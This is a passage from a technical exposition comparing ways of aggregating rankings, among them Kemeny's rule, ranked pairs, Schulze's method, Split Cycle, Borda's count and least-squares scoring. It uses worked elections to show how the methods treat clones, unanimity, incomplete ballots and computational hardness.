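Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives another argument, which goes back to Condorcet. Suppose the options have a correct order and voters disagree because they make mistakes. In Young's example, they are judging which of three policies would reduce crime most per dollar: more police, longer prison sentences or training for ex-convicts. Suppose also that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than ½, and that all the judgments are independent. If a ranking is correct and agrees with s of the T pairwise votes, the probability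 of those votes is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(T − s). This is highest when s is highest, so Kemeny's ranking is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the correct order.

When majority preferences among three options form a cycle, this rule reverses the majority with the smallest margin. Young takes an example from Condorcet in which 60 voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. Reversing the narrowest result, a over b, gives the ranking b, c, a, which agrees with 104 of the 180 pairwise votes, more than any other ranking. Slater's rule cannot choose between the three ways of breaking the cycle.

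The most likely ranking can still be very unlikely to be correct. Suppose that the voters in the four-option election are right 60% of the time and that all 24 strict rankings were equally likely beforehand. The most likely ranking, b, c, d, a, then has only an 11% chance of being correct. Option c is more likely to be best than b, by 38% to 31%, because many fairly likely rankings start with c and only a few start with b. Option b overtakes c only if voters are right more than about 72% of the time. A committee that only wants to pick the best option should therefore not simply take the top of Kemeny's ranking.

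The model also makes equal votes hard to defend when some voters are known to judge better than others. It gives each voter a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), so a voter who is right 90% of the time should count about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time.

If voters want different things, there is no correct order to estimate. Young recommends Kemeny's ranking as a compromise in this case because it is the median of the ballots, which minimises the sum of the distances to them. An alternative is the mean, which minimises the sum of the squared distances. Suppose that 21 of 41 voters rank a, b, c, while 5 rank b, c, a, 4 rank c, a, b, and 11 rank c, b, a. The median is a, b, c and the mean is b, a, c. Young objects that the 11 voters move b above a in the mean only because their first choice, c, puts their ballots so far from the majority's.

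But if 21 of 41 voters submit the same ranking, Kemeny's rule selects that ranking and the other 20 voters have no influence. Lederer, Peters and Wąs provide axioms for the mean in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024). They keep neutrality and consistency, replace the Condorcet property with a proportionality requirement for electorates with only two different rankings, and add a continuity condition. The choice between median and mean depends on whether a majority should decide the whole ranking or only a share proportional to its size.

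### Clones and irrelevant options

The four-option election also shows a well-known weakness of both rules, which is that adding a clone of one option can change the result. Here d is a clone of c, because all three voters rank it immediately below c. Without d, the options a, b and c form a cycle with equal margins, and the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b tie for best. With d added, b beats both c and d, and both of them beat a. The best ranking then overrules only a's win over b, so b wins outright. If a had the clone instead, c would win. The supporters of b therefore gain if someone nominates a slightly worse copy of c.

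This method can go wrong when two options, c and d, are almost the same. Its maximum-likelihood model treats "b over c" and "b over d" as independent evidence, so it counts nearly the same judgment twice. Ranked pairs, which accepts the largest majorities first, was designed to resist such near-duplicates, known as clones.

Young has a partial reply to worries about irrelevant options. Kemeny's rule satisfies local independence: if some options occupy consecutive places in the ranking, removing all the others does not change their order. Otherwise, we could reorder them within those places and override fewer votes. Adding options that end up at the bottom therefore cannot change the order at the top, and adding attractive but unavailable options cannot change the order at the bottom. Young proves that no other rule combines this property with anonymity, neutrality, consistency and respect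 for unanimity. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) credits a 1988 paper by Young with a version that requires independence only at the top and bottom of the ranking.

Local independence doesn't help with clones, because clones can land in the middle of the ranking. In the ranking b, c, d, a, removing either b or a leaves the others in the same order. Removing c leaves b, d and a, which are not consecutive in the original ranking. These three form a cycle, and two of the three tied rankings put a above b, so whether b finishes above a can depend on whether c is running.

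Phung and Hamel worry instead that voters often rank a few favourites carefully and put the rest in an arbitrary order. Kemeny's rule gives those arbitrary comparisons full weight. Phung and Hamel study a version of the rule that compares the top choices from every set of two or three options, much as the top-difference distance compares choices from menus. This version gives more weight to the tops of the ballots but violates the Condorcet criterion. An option that wins two thirds of the votes against every rival can still lose, although one that wins three quarters cannot.

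### Several best rankings

If a fourth voter, with the ranking d, a, b, c, joins the election, the optimal rankings are exactly the four ballots. Each option is first in one of them and last in another, and no two options appear in the same order in all four. Tying all four options seems the fairest response to such a symmetrical disagreement, but Kemeny's rule does not allow it. On strict ballots, the penalty for tying a set of options is the average of the penalties for ranking them in any order and in its reverse. Unless the vote between every pair in the set is tied, some strict order has a lower penalty.

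A group that needs a single ranking could break ties with an order of priority fixed in advance. *Strategy-proof aggregation rules in median semilattices with applications to preference aggregation* (2022) says this order is why such versions of Kemeny's rule usually violate neutrality. Breaking ties this way can also let one ballot change the result greatly. In a construction from *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026), one voter's misreport changes the counts of two tied rankings by 1 each, which switches the result from one to the other. With ten options, this can raise the number of pairs on which the result agrees with the voter's true ranking from 1 to 35, out of 45.

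### Finding and checking the ranking

With four options, we can compare all 24 strict rankings by hand, but ten options have more than 3.6 million. Finding a Kemeny ranking means choosing which majority results to reverse so as to remove every cycle while overriding the fewest votes. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

The problem is hard even with few voters. Dwork and colleagues showed this for four voters in 2001, and Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues proved it for seven in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017). The case of three voters was harder to settle because three voters cannot produce every pattern of majorities, and some patterns on eight options need five voters.

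In July 2026, Peters showed that the problem is hard with three voters. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof in about four hours, building on its earlier proof for five voters, and Peters simplified it and checked it in the proof-checking language Lean. Every margin in the construction is 1, so Slater's rule is also hard with three voters, and only elections with one or two voters are easy.

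Checking a result is also difficult. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) shows that deciding whether a given ranking is optimal is coNP-complete even with three voters. So if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, some optimal rankings have no short proof that they are optimal. That is a drawback in a public election, where the losing side may want to verify the result.

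These results describe the worst cases. Young considers the calculation almost trivial for up to six options. For larger elections, the extended Condorcet criterion lets us divide the options into groups and solve each group separately. Betzler and colleagues found another shortcut for any option whose pairwise votes are all decided by at least three to one, in either direction. Those votes settle its place relative to every other option. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (2025) develops further conditions that fix the order of a pair in advance.

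When there are no cycles and no tied votes, the majority relation is the Kemeny ranking and is easy to compute. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) cites several studies that suggest cycles are rare in real elections. Cycles are impossible if the options lie on a line, as tax rates do, and every voter prefers the closer of any two options on the same side of their favourite.

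## Accepting the largest majorities first

Kemeny's rule adds up the margins it overrules, so several small majorities can together outweigh a large one. Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, avoids this by dealing with the largest majorities first:

1. List the majority preferences from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Go down the list and accept each preference, unless it would complete a cycle with preferences already accepted. In that case, skip it.
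3. Rank the options in the order that the accepted preferences imply.

If no vote is tied, the rule always gives a full strict ranking, because it skips a preference only when the accepted ones already rank that pair the other way.

Suppose 23 voters rank the options w, x, y and z. Nine rank them x, y, w, z; six rank them y, z, w, x; five rank them z, w, x, y; two rank them w, y, z, x; and one ranks them z, x, y, w.

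| Majority preference | Votes | Margin | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| y over z | 17 to 6 | 11 | accept |
| y over w | 16 to 7 | 9 | accept |
| x over y | 15 to 8 | 7 | accept |
| z over x | 14 to 9 | 5 | skip: x is above y, and y above z |
| w over x | 13 to 10 | 3 | skip: x is above y, and y above w |
| z over w | 12 to 11 | 1 | accept |

The result is x, y, z, w, which overrules majorities with margins of 5 and 3. Kemeny's rule overrules only the majority with a margin of 7 and returns y, z, w, x. Option x is therefore first under one rule and last under the other, although the first ranking contradicts 59 of the 138 pairwise votes and Kemeny's contradicts 58.

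### Unanimous preferences

If every voter strictly prefers one option to another, the margin equals the number of voters, so ranked pairs processes all such preferences before any others. They cannot form a cycle, because every voter's own ranking would then contain that cycle. The rule therefore accepts all of them, whatever order it processes them in. When ballots rank all the options without ties, the result is a completion of the Pareto relation.

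The same argument protects the near-unanimous majorities that Kemeny's rule always keeps, because they are also too large to form a cycle.

Ties on the ballots can break the guarantee. Suppose voter 1 ranks e, f, g, h; voter 2 ranks g, h, and then e and f tied; and voter 3 ranks h, then e and f tied, then g. Nobody prefers f to e, and voter 1 prefers e to f. But every majority has a margin of 1, so the group may accept f over g, g over h and h over e first. It must then skip e over f, so f finishes first and e last.

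### A family that contains all three rules

*p-Orderings* (Aazami and Bray, 2025) places Slater's rule, Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs in a single family. For a given p above 0, a p-ordering is a ranking that minimizes (m₁ᵖ + … + mₖᵖ)^(1/p), the p-norm of the margins m₁, …, mₖ of the majorities it overrules.

As p falls towards 0, each mᵖ approaches 1, so the sum approaches the number of overruled majorities, which Slater's rule minimises. At p = 1 the sum is the total of the overruled margins, which Kemeny's rule minimises. Larger margins count for more as p grows. If all the margins are different and nonzero, then for every large enough p each margin outweighs all the smaller ones combined. The ranking with the smallest sum then keeps every majority it can without giving up a larger one, as ranked pairs does.

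In the 23-voter election, the choice is between overruling the majority with a margin of 7 and overruling the two with margins of 5 and 3. Every other way of breaking the cycles is worse for all p.

| p | 7ᵖ | 5ᵖ + 3ᵖ | p-ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | near 1 | near 2 | y, z, w, x |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | y, z, w, x |
| 1.25 | 11.39 | 11.42 | y, z, w, x |
| 1.26 | 11.61 | 11.59 | x, y, z, w |
| 2 | 49 | 34 | x, y, z, w |

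The change comes just above Kemeny's rule. Aazami and Bray's general bound guarantees the ranked-pairs result here only from about p = 18.8.

Aazami and Bray give conditions under which the penalty for overruling a margin must be a constant times a power of that margin. Suppose each overruled margin m adds a penalty f(m), where f is continuous and depends only on the margin's size. They require that penalties are never negative, that a larger margin never gets a smaller penalty, and that multiplying every margin by the same number multiplies every penalty by a common factor. The last condition reflects the idea that copying every ballot ten times should not change the ranking. It implies that f(st) × f(1) = f(s) × f(t), and the only continuous functions that satisfy all the conditions are f(m) = c·mᵖ, with c and p at least 0.

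These conditions assume that penalties add up pair by pair, and they leave p open, so they don't favour any of the three rules. But only p = 1 can satisfy Young and Levenglick's consistency axiom, which concerns merging two groups that share a chosen ranking. Every p-ordering treats options alike, and it has their Condorcet property because swapping two neighbours affects only the penalty for that pair. Their theorem therefore rules out every other value of p.

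*Majority rule in the absence of a majority* (Nehring and Pivato, 2019) defends a weaker principle, that larger supermajorities should override smaller ones. Under its criterion, one ranking beats another if it keeps at least as many majorities above every size threshold, and more above at least one. In the 23-voter election, the ranking x, y, z, w keeps all three majorities with margins of 7 or more, and four majorities in total. The ranking y, z, w, x keeps only two of those three, but five in total. Neither ranking beats the other, so the principle permits both.

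### When margins are equal

In the four-option election with three voters, ranked pairs first accepts c over d, which has a margin of 3. The other five majorities all have a margin of 1, and the result depends on which of the 120 possible orders the group considers them in.

| Result | Majorities skipped | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|
| b, c, d, a | a over b | 60 |
| a, b, c, d | c over a, d over a | 22 |
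| c, d, a, b | b over c, b over d | 22 |
| c, a, b, d | b over c, d over a | 16 |

All four results put c above d, but any of a, b and c can come first. The p-ordering here is b, c, d, a for every p, because overruling one margin of 1 always carries a smaller penalty than overruling two. So when margins are equal, raising p does not necessarily reproduce ranked pairs.

Tideman originally counted an option as a winner if it won under at least one tie-breaking order. This treats all voters equally and all options equally, but *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) notes that finding all the winners is NP-hard. With a fixed tie-breaking order the calculation is quick, whereas finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard.

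*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair that Thomas Zavist and Tideman proposed in 1989. One voter's ballot decides the order in which the group considers pairs with equal margins. Pairs that include this voter's favourite come first, then the remaining pairs that include the second choice, and so on.

Setting the order does not necessarily help a voter, because their favourite's defeats come up as early as its victories. If voter 1's ballot sets the order, the group accepts a over b, c over a and d over a, which gives c, d, a, b. Voter 2's ballot leads to a, b, c, d, and voter 3's to b, c, d, a, so both of these voters get their last choice as the winner. The rule still violates anonymity, because the result depends on whose ballot the group uses. Tideman later suggested choosing every option that wins under some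 voter's ballot, which restores anonymity and here gives a, b and c.

### Schulze's method and Split Cycle

Two other rules use the strength of chains of majority preferences instead of going through the majorities in order. A chain's strength is the smallest margin in it.

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018) puts x above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest from y to x. More than 200 organisations use the method, including Debian, a large software project.

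The method's strict preferences are always transitive. To prove this, write P(x, y) for the strength of the strongest chain from x to y, or 0 if there is none. Since we can join chains, P(x, z) is at least the smaller of P(x, y) and P(y, z). Suppose the method puts x above y and y above z, but not x above z. Then P(z, x) is at least P(x, z), and therefore at least the smaller of P(x, y) and P(y, z).

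- If P(x, y) is the smaller, the chain from y through z to x is at least as strong as P(x, y), which contradicts x being above y.
- If P(y, z) is the smaller, the chain from z through x to y is at least as strong as P(y, z), which contradicts y being above z.

*Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes a more cautious rule. It discards every majority preference that has the smallest margin in some cycle, and counts the remaining preferences as defeats. Equivalently, x defeats y if a majority prefers x to y and its margin is greater than the strength of every chain from y back to x. The defeats cannot form a cycle, because the rule would have discarded the one with the smallest margin. If we treat all other pairs as unranked, the relation is Suzumura-consistent and so has a completion.

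Both rules keep unanimous strict preferences. Any chain of majorities leading from the less preferred option back to the preferred one must contain a majority that is not unanimous, because otherwise every voter's ranking would contain a cycle. The chain is therefore weaker than the unanimous preference.

In the 23-voter election, Schulze's method gives the full ranking x, y, z, w. Split Cycle keeps only x over y, y over z and y over w. It discards z over w, which ranked pairs accepted, because it is the weakest preference in the cycle x, y, z, w. All completions of the three remaining preferences put x first and y second, but they can rank z and w in either order or tie them.

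In the three-voter election, the strongest chains in both directions have strength 1 for every pair except c and d. The strongest chain from c to d has strength 3, and the strongest chain back has strength 1. Both rules therefore keep only "c above d", which was already in the Pareto relation, so all 31 completions remain possible.

Holliday and Pacuit suggest choosing a winner by a lottery or a runoff among the undefeated options, here a, b and c. Schulze instead uses a tie-breaking order over the majority preferences to produce a complete ranking. Such ties are rare in large elections. In Holliday and Pacuit's simulations with very many voters, Split Cycle left an average of 1.01 winners with four candidates and 1.16 with ten. Even when there is only one winner, the rule may not have ranked the losers.

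### Clones and near-clones

Options form a set of clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes which options outside the set win or whether one of the clones wins. Without this property, people can sometimes nominate candidates as a tactic. Berker and colleagues report that Tideman once won a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

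Split Cycle and Schulze's method are independent of clones, and so is ranked pairs with Zavist and Tideman's repair. An outside option has the same margin against every clone in a set, so we can replace one clone in a chain with another without weakening the chain. A new clone therefore creates more chains between the other options but no stronger ones. Kemeny's rule instead adds margins, so it counts the same victories again for each new clone.

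In the three-voter election, c and d are clones. Adding d turns a tie between a, b and c into a win for b under Kemeny's rule and every other p-ordering. Under Split Cycle, a, b and c are undefeated with or without d.

Ranked pairs is fully protected only with the repair. If the group orders equal margins at random, adding d raises b's chance of winning from one third to one half. If a randomly drawn voter sets the order instead, a, b and c each keep a one-third chance.

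The 23-voter election shows a similar effect with a less exact copy, since only 20 of the voters place w and z next to each other. Without w, Kemeny's rule agrees with ranked pairs on x, y and z, because the majority it must overrule, z over x, has a margin of only 5. With w, putting x first would also overrule the majority for w over x, bringing the total of the overruled margins to 8, so x drops from first to last.

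But clone independence doesn't cover near-clones, and ranked pairs can also go wrong with them. Suppose 15 voters all prefer e to f, and 13 of them rank f immediately below e. The other margins are e over g by 9, f over g by 7, h over f by 5, g over h by 3 and h over e by 1. Ranked pairs accepts the four largest majorities, skips g over h, accepts h over e, and elects h. If f withdraws, the rule accepts e over g and g over h, skips h over e, and elects e. So e loses because f is running, even though every voter prefers e to f. Kemeny's rule also elects h when f runs and e when f withdraws.

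Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025) prove in *The River Method* that adding an option that everyone ranks below another can change the winner under ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle. Their rule, River, avoids this by adding a restriction to ranked pairs. It also skips any preference against an option that has already lost in an accepted preference. River elects e with or without f. When margins are equal, the guarantee needs a suitable tie-breaking order. But River accepts only one defeat for each losing option, so its result is a tree with the winner at the top, and many pairs remain unranked.

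### Reasons for overruling a majority

Zavist and Tideman proved that whenever ranked pairs places one option above another against a majority, a chain of majority preferences leads down the ranking from the first to the second, and every margin in the chain is at least as large as the overruled one. In the 23-voter election, ranked pairs places x above z even though 14 voters prefer z to x. This can be justified by the chain from x to z, since x beat y by 15 to 8 and y beat z by 17 to 6, both larger margins than z's over x.

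Kemeny's rule can't be defended this way to the 15 voters who prefer x to y. Every chain from y back to x includes either z over x, which won by only 14 to 9, or w over x, which won by 13 to 10. The rule is justified instead by the fact that its ranking overrides the fewest votes in total. That may satisfy someone who wants the best overall compromise, but it doesn't explain why a larger majority should give way to smaller ones.

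Jobst Heitzig's *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* (2002) contains the idea of answering a majority with a chain of equally strong ones. Döring and colleagues call an option immune if every majority against it can be answered this way, and all the winners under ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle are immune. When Döring and colleagues applied ranked pairs to the 2004 results of 14 baseball teams, the resulting diagram contained nearly every defeat, and it is hard to pick out the relevant chain in it.

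Holliday and Pacuit do not think a chain is a good enough reason to defeat an option. If a majority prefers d to a, they find it hard to justify telling d's supporters that a has defeated d because of how a and d did against other options. Under Split Cycle, therefore, an option never defeats another that a majority prefers to it. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022) derive the rule from axioms that include a weakened form of independence of irrelevant alternatives and a requirement to keep every majority preference that is not in a cycle. Split Cycle also has the advantage that extra voters who rank an option first can never make it lose, whereas they can under ranked pairs and Schulze's method.

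These are good reasons to prefer Split Cycle for choosing a set of possible winners, but they are weaker if the group needs a full ranking. In the 23-voter election, Split Cycle leaves x and z unranked but keeps x over y and y over z. Every completion must therefore put x above z, although a majority prefers z to x.

The strongest argument for minimising total disagreement comes from elections in which one option loses to many others. Suppose x beats y by 7, y beats each of ten other options by 9, and each of those ten beats x by 5. Ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle all elect x, even though it loses to ten of its eleven rivals. Kemeny's rule, which minimises total disagreement, puts x last, because this overrules only one majority, with a margin of 7, while electing x overrules ten majorities whose margins total 50.

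If the ten options are slightly different wordings of the same proposal, x has in effect lost once, and Kemeny's rule counts that loss ten times. If they are ten different proposals, x has lost ten separate comparisons, and it seems wrong to put x first because of its win over y. All these rules use only the margins, which can be the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the group would have to check on the ballots whether voters rank the ten options next to one another.

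## Ranking by scores when ballots are incomplete

Voters often leave some pairs unranked, because there are too many options or because they know only a few of them. A group that still needs a full ranking can complete the members' ballots and then combine them, or it can combine the comparisons members did make and then complete the group's relation, usually by scoring each option. Completing the ballots first suits cases where members have preferences they did not report.

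### Borda's count

Jean-Charles de Borda's count, from 1784, gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. In the four-option election, c gets 6 points, b 5, a 4 and d 3, so the ranking is c, b, a, d. A voter who prefers one option to another gives the preferred option more points, so when ballots are complete and have no ties, the ranking is a completion of the Pareto relation.

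Kemeny's rule ranks the same election b, c, d, a. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin on how far Kemeny's ranking can differ from Borda's. Kemeny's winner always has more Borda points than Kemeny's loser, and Kemeny's rule always ranks Borda's winner above Borda's loser. Beyond that, the two rankings can differ in any way.

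Adding a clone can also change the result of Borda's count. Without d, the options a, b and c tie on 3 points each. Adding d, which every voter ranks just below c, makes c the winner, so the supporters of c gain by nominating a slightly worse copy of it.

*Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 1997) surveys more than forty sets of axioms for scoring rules. The best known set is H. Peyton Young's for Borda's count, which is the only way of choosing winners that treats options alike, elects a lone voter's favourite, ties all the options when every pairwise vote is tied, and is consistent when groups merge. Because this consistency applies to winners, Borda's count can't always elect an option that beats all the others in pairwise votes. If three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, then a wins both its pairwise votes, but b wins the Borda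 count by 7 points to 6.

### Completing the ballots first

Suppose the group uses Borda's count, and voter 3 has ranked c first but has not yet ranked a, b or d. Voters 1 and 2 together give 3 points to a, 5 to b, 3 to c and 1 to d. Voter 3's first-place ranking brings c to 6, so the winner depends on where voter 3 puts b.

| b's place on voter 3's ballot | b's points | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| second | 7 | b |
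| third | 6 | b and c tie |
| last | 5 | c |

A possible winner is an option that wins in at least one completion of the ballots, and a necessary winner is one that wins in all of them. Here b and c are possible winners, and there is no necessary winner. Options a and d cannot win because they can reach only 5 and 3 points. The group therefore needs to ask voter 3 how b compares with a and d, but not how a compares with d. Pini, Rossi and colleagues point out in *Computing possible and necessary winners from incomplete partially-ordered preferences* that a group can stop asking questions once every possible winner is also a necessary winner.

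Pini, Rossi and colleagues show in *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation* that, with many options, finding the possible winners is NP-complete for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. It is NP-hard even to find a list that contains all the possible winners and is at most a fixed multiple of the correct length. The problem is easy for rules that decide each pair separately and never move an option down when it gains support, because only the two extreme ways of filling each gap need checking. The strong Pareto rule meets these conditions, but Borda's count and Kemeny's rule do not.

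Pini and colleagues define a completion as filling in only the unknown preferences, leaving unranked any pair that a member cannot compare, such as a novel and a biography. Ranking such a pair would count a preference that the member does not have.

### Least-squares scores

Borda's count does not work well when voters compare some options more often than others, because an option can collect points just by appearing on more ballots. The least-squares method instead looks for scores whose differences match the observed margins as closely as possible. Let n(x, y) be the number of voters who compare x and y, and M(x, y) the margin for x among them. The method chooses scores s that minimise the sum, over all pairs that anyone has compared, of

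n(x, y) × (s(x) − s(y) − M(x, y)/n(x, y))².

At the minimum, every option x satisfies

Σ n(x, y) × (s(x) − s(y)) = Σ M(x, y),

where both sums run over the other options y. Only differences between scores matter, so we can require the scores to sum to zero. If the same number n of voters compare every pair of the m options, the left side becomes n × m × s(x). An option's score is then its total margin divided by nm, which gives the same order as Borda's count. The solution is unique only if chains of comparisons connect all the options. Otherwise the method says nothing about how one unconnected group compares with another.

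In the four-option election, the scores are ¼ for c, 1/12 for b, −1/12 for a and −¼ for d. The differences between these scores exactly match the average margins for c over a and b over d. On each of the other four pairs they leave a remainder of ½, in favour of a over b, b over c, c over d and d over a, which forms a cycle through all four options. Jiang and colleagues prove that the remainder is always cyclic in the sense that, once we weight each pair by its number of comparisons, the flow into each option equals the flow out.

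The cyclicity ratio measures the size of the remainders. It is the sum of the squared remainders divided by the sum of the squared average margins, with the same weights. In the election the ratio is 9/14, or 64%. A positive ratio does not imply that the group's preferences contain a cycle. If all voters submitted the same ranking of four options, the ratio would still be 1/6, because every margin would be 100%, and scores that put neighbours 100% apart must put first and last place further apart.

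Jiang and colleagues applied the method to six films on Netflix and report a ratio of 0.30 when they used only which of two films a viewer rated higher. Most of the trouble came from two films, *Witness* and *October Sky*, whose order they say should not be trusted. (They also report a ratio of 1.15 for another measure of the margins. Their own definition rules this out, because the remainder cannot be larger than the whole, so it is unclear what the three published ratios measure.)

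### Who an option was compared with

When some comparisons are missing, an option's results are hard to interpret without knowing how good its opponents were. Chebotarev and Shamis turn this idea into two axioms in *From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization*.

- **Self-consistency:** suppose we can pair off the comparisons of x with those of y so that x always does at least as well as y, against an opponent that the final ranking places at least as high. Then x must rank at least as high as y, and strictly higher if any result or opponent is strictly better.
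- **Self-consistent monotonicity:** the same holds if x also has some extra wins, or y some extra losses.

They give an example with two voters and four options. One voter prefers f and g to h and knows nothing about e. The other prefers e to g and knows nothing about f or h. The second axiom allows only the ranking e, f, g, h. Options f and g both beat h, but g also lost to e, so f must be above g. Options e and f have one win each, but e beat g, which is better than the h that f beat, so e must be above f.

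| Option | Results | Total margin | Least squares | Generalised row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | beat g | 1 | 1 | 2.35 |
| f | beat h | 1 | 0 | 1.65 |
| g | beat h, lost to e | 0 | 0 | −0.24 |
| h | lost to f and g | −2 | −1 | −3.76 |

The total margin ties e with f because it ignores their opponents. This tie violates both axioms. Least squares satisfies self-consistency, but here it violates self-consistent monotonicity by tying f with g. It can fit g's extra loss by giving e a high score, so the loss doesn't lower g's score.

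The last column uses a method that Pavel Chebotarev proposed in 1989. It starts from the total margin and corrects it for the strength of the opponents. The score x(i) of option i is the sum, over all its comparisons, of

r + ε × (x(k) − x(i) + rNm),

where k is the opponent, r is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, N is the number of voters and m the number of options. When ε is 0 this is the total margin, and as ε grows the ranking approaches that of least squares. Chebotarev and Shamis prove that the method satisfies both axioms if ε is positive and at most 1/(N(m − 2)), which is ¼ here. Up to that limit, a win never contributes a negative amount to a score.

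None of the optimisation methods tested, including versions of Kemeny's and Slater's rules, satisfies self-consistent monotonicity. In the example, three rankings agree with every comparison (e, f, g, h; f, e, g, h; and e, g, f, h), and Kemeny's rule cannot choose among them because it counts only which option is higher. Any method that always returns strict rankings fails even self-consistency, which requires a tie when three options each beat one other in a cycle.

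Chebotarev and Shamis argue that the group will act on only one of the three rankings, so that one has to make sense by itself. This is their reply to the possible objection that judging each ranking separately is unfair because the three together are the rule's answer.

Scoring each ballot separately and then combining the scores also fails. Chebotarev and Shamis show this in *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two* with an example of nine judges. Three judges compare only p and q and prefer p, three compare only p and r and find them equal, and three compare only q and s and find them equal. Any such method that treats all judges alike and all options alike must tie r and s, because they appear on the ballots in the same way. Self-consistency then requires p and q to tie, because r's only results are ties with p and s's only results are ties with q. But it also requires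 p to rank above q, because p beat q and their other results are equally good.

Csató (2016), in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, proves that no self-consistent scoring method can satisfy another kind of independence, which requires that the order of two options not depend on comparisons between two others. Suppose p ties with q and s, q also ties with r, s beats r, and nobody compares the other pairs. Self-consistency puts p above r, because p did better against q and s, and puts s above q, because s did better against p and r. If q were at least as high as p, then s would be above r, so p would have tied with stronger opponents than q did. Self-consistency would then put p above q, a contradiction, so p must be above q. If r had beaten s instead, the same argument would put q above p, so the order of p and q depends on a comparison that involves neither.

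Csató finds self-consistency harder to dispute than this kind of independence, and the example supports that view. The comparison of r with s is relevant to p and q because it shows how good their opponents were. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, all options face the same opponents, and Borda's count satisfies both conditions.

### How much a short ballot should count

Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, study rules in which the weight of a comparison depends on how many comparisons its voter made. The group chooses the ranking for which the comparisons that agree with it have the largest total weight. On complete ballots all the weights are equal, so these rules reduce to Kemeny's rule. If the group wants only a winner and counts only the comparisons that the winner wins, the same procedure becomes Borda's count.

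Suppose one student ranks three of twenty essays and another ranks all twenty. The first ranking gives 3 pairwise comparisons and the second gives 190. If every comparison has the same weight, the second student has over sixty times as much total influence. If each student's comparisons are instead weighted in inverse proportion to how many they made, both students have the same total influence, but each of the first student's comparisons counts over sixty times as much as each of the second's.

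Each choice follows from one axiom. Restricted majoritarianism requires the ranking to follow the majority's order of x and y if nobody compares either with a third option. Only constant weights guarantee this. With any other weights, a bare majority in a large enough group could lose to a minority whose ballots weigh more.

The other axiom, single splitting, applies when k voters who would each make one comparison, all different and compatible, agree to each report all k. It requires that this pact leave the result unchanged. Every comparison then has k supporters instead of one, so each must have 1/k of the weight it would have on a one-comparison ballot. No weight rule satisfies both axioms.

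Inverse weights don't neutralise every pact. Suppose one voter reports only a preference for q over p, another reports only a preference for p over q, and a third reports preferences on two other pairs. The vote on p and q is tied. If the second and third voters pool their preferences, each reports three comparisons, weighted ⅓ apiece. Then p over q has a total weight of ⅔ and loses to q over p, which has a weight of 1.

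### Overruling everyone who compared a pair

Suppose one voter compares only a and b and prefers a. Five others compare only b and c and prefer b, and five more compare only c and a and prefer c. Everyone who compared a with b preferred a, yet all these methods put b first and a last:

- Least squares gives b a score of 4/7, c a score of 0 and a a score of −4/7.
- Kemeny's rule returns b, c, a, which overrides one vote. Any ranking with a above b overrides at least five.
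- Ranked pairs accepts b over c and c over a, and must then skip a over b.

Changing the weights does not help, because every ballot contains exactly one comparison.

Self-consistent monotonicity even requires b to be above a. Suppose a ranked at least as high as b. There are three places for c.

- If c is between them or tied with either, we can match b's loss to a with one of a's losses to c, and one of b's wins over c with a's win over b. The rest of b's results are wins over c, and the rest of a's are losses to c, so b must be above a.
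- If c is above both, b's five wins over c are better than c's five wins over a. Its loss to a is no worse than one of c's losses to b, and c has four more losses, so b must be above c.
- If c is below both, c's five losses to b are more excusable than a's five losses to c. Its win over a is at least as good as a's win over b, and c has four more wins, so c must be above a.

Each case contradicts its own assumption.

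This first version is not a strong objection to the methods, because the three groups' preferences form a cycle and any ranking must contradict at least one of them. It seems better to contradict one voter than five. But suppose each group of five gains a sixth member who disagrees with the rest. Then only the comparison of a over b has no dissenter. A ranking could keep it, but least squares, Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs still return b, c, a, which places b above a.

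The proofs that Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs respect unanimity do not apply here. The swapping proof for Kemeny's rule assumes that a voter who prefers a to b, and b to c, also prefers a to c. Ten of the eleven voters in the first version have no preference between a and b, so we cannot make that inference from their views about c. Swapping a and b would satisfy one voter and override ten votes. Under ranked pairs, a over b no longer comes first, because its margin is only 1.

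Both proofs still work when voters leave other pairs unranked, if every voter prefers a to b and every ballot is transitive.

Transitivity also matters, because Kemeny's rule can overrule a unanimous preference when ballots contain cycles. Suppose three voters all prefer a to b and rank four other options in the same order. For each of those four, two of the three voters prefer b to it and two prefer it to a, so some ballots must contain cycles. Kemeny's rule puts b first and a last. This overrules a margin of 3 for a over b, but any ranking with a above b would overrule at least four margins of 1. Ranked pairs keeps a above b here because it accepts the unanimous preferences first, and they don't form a cycle.

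### A Pareto principle for incomplete ballots

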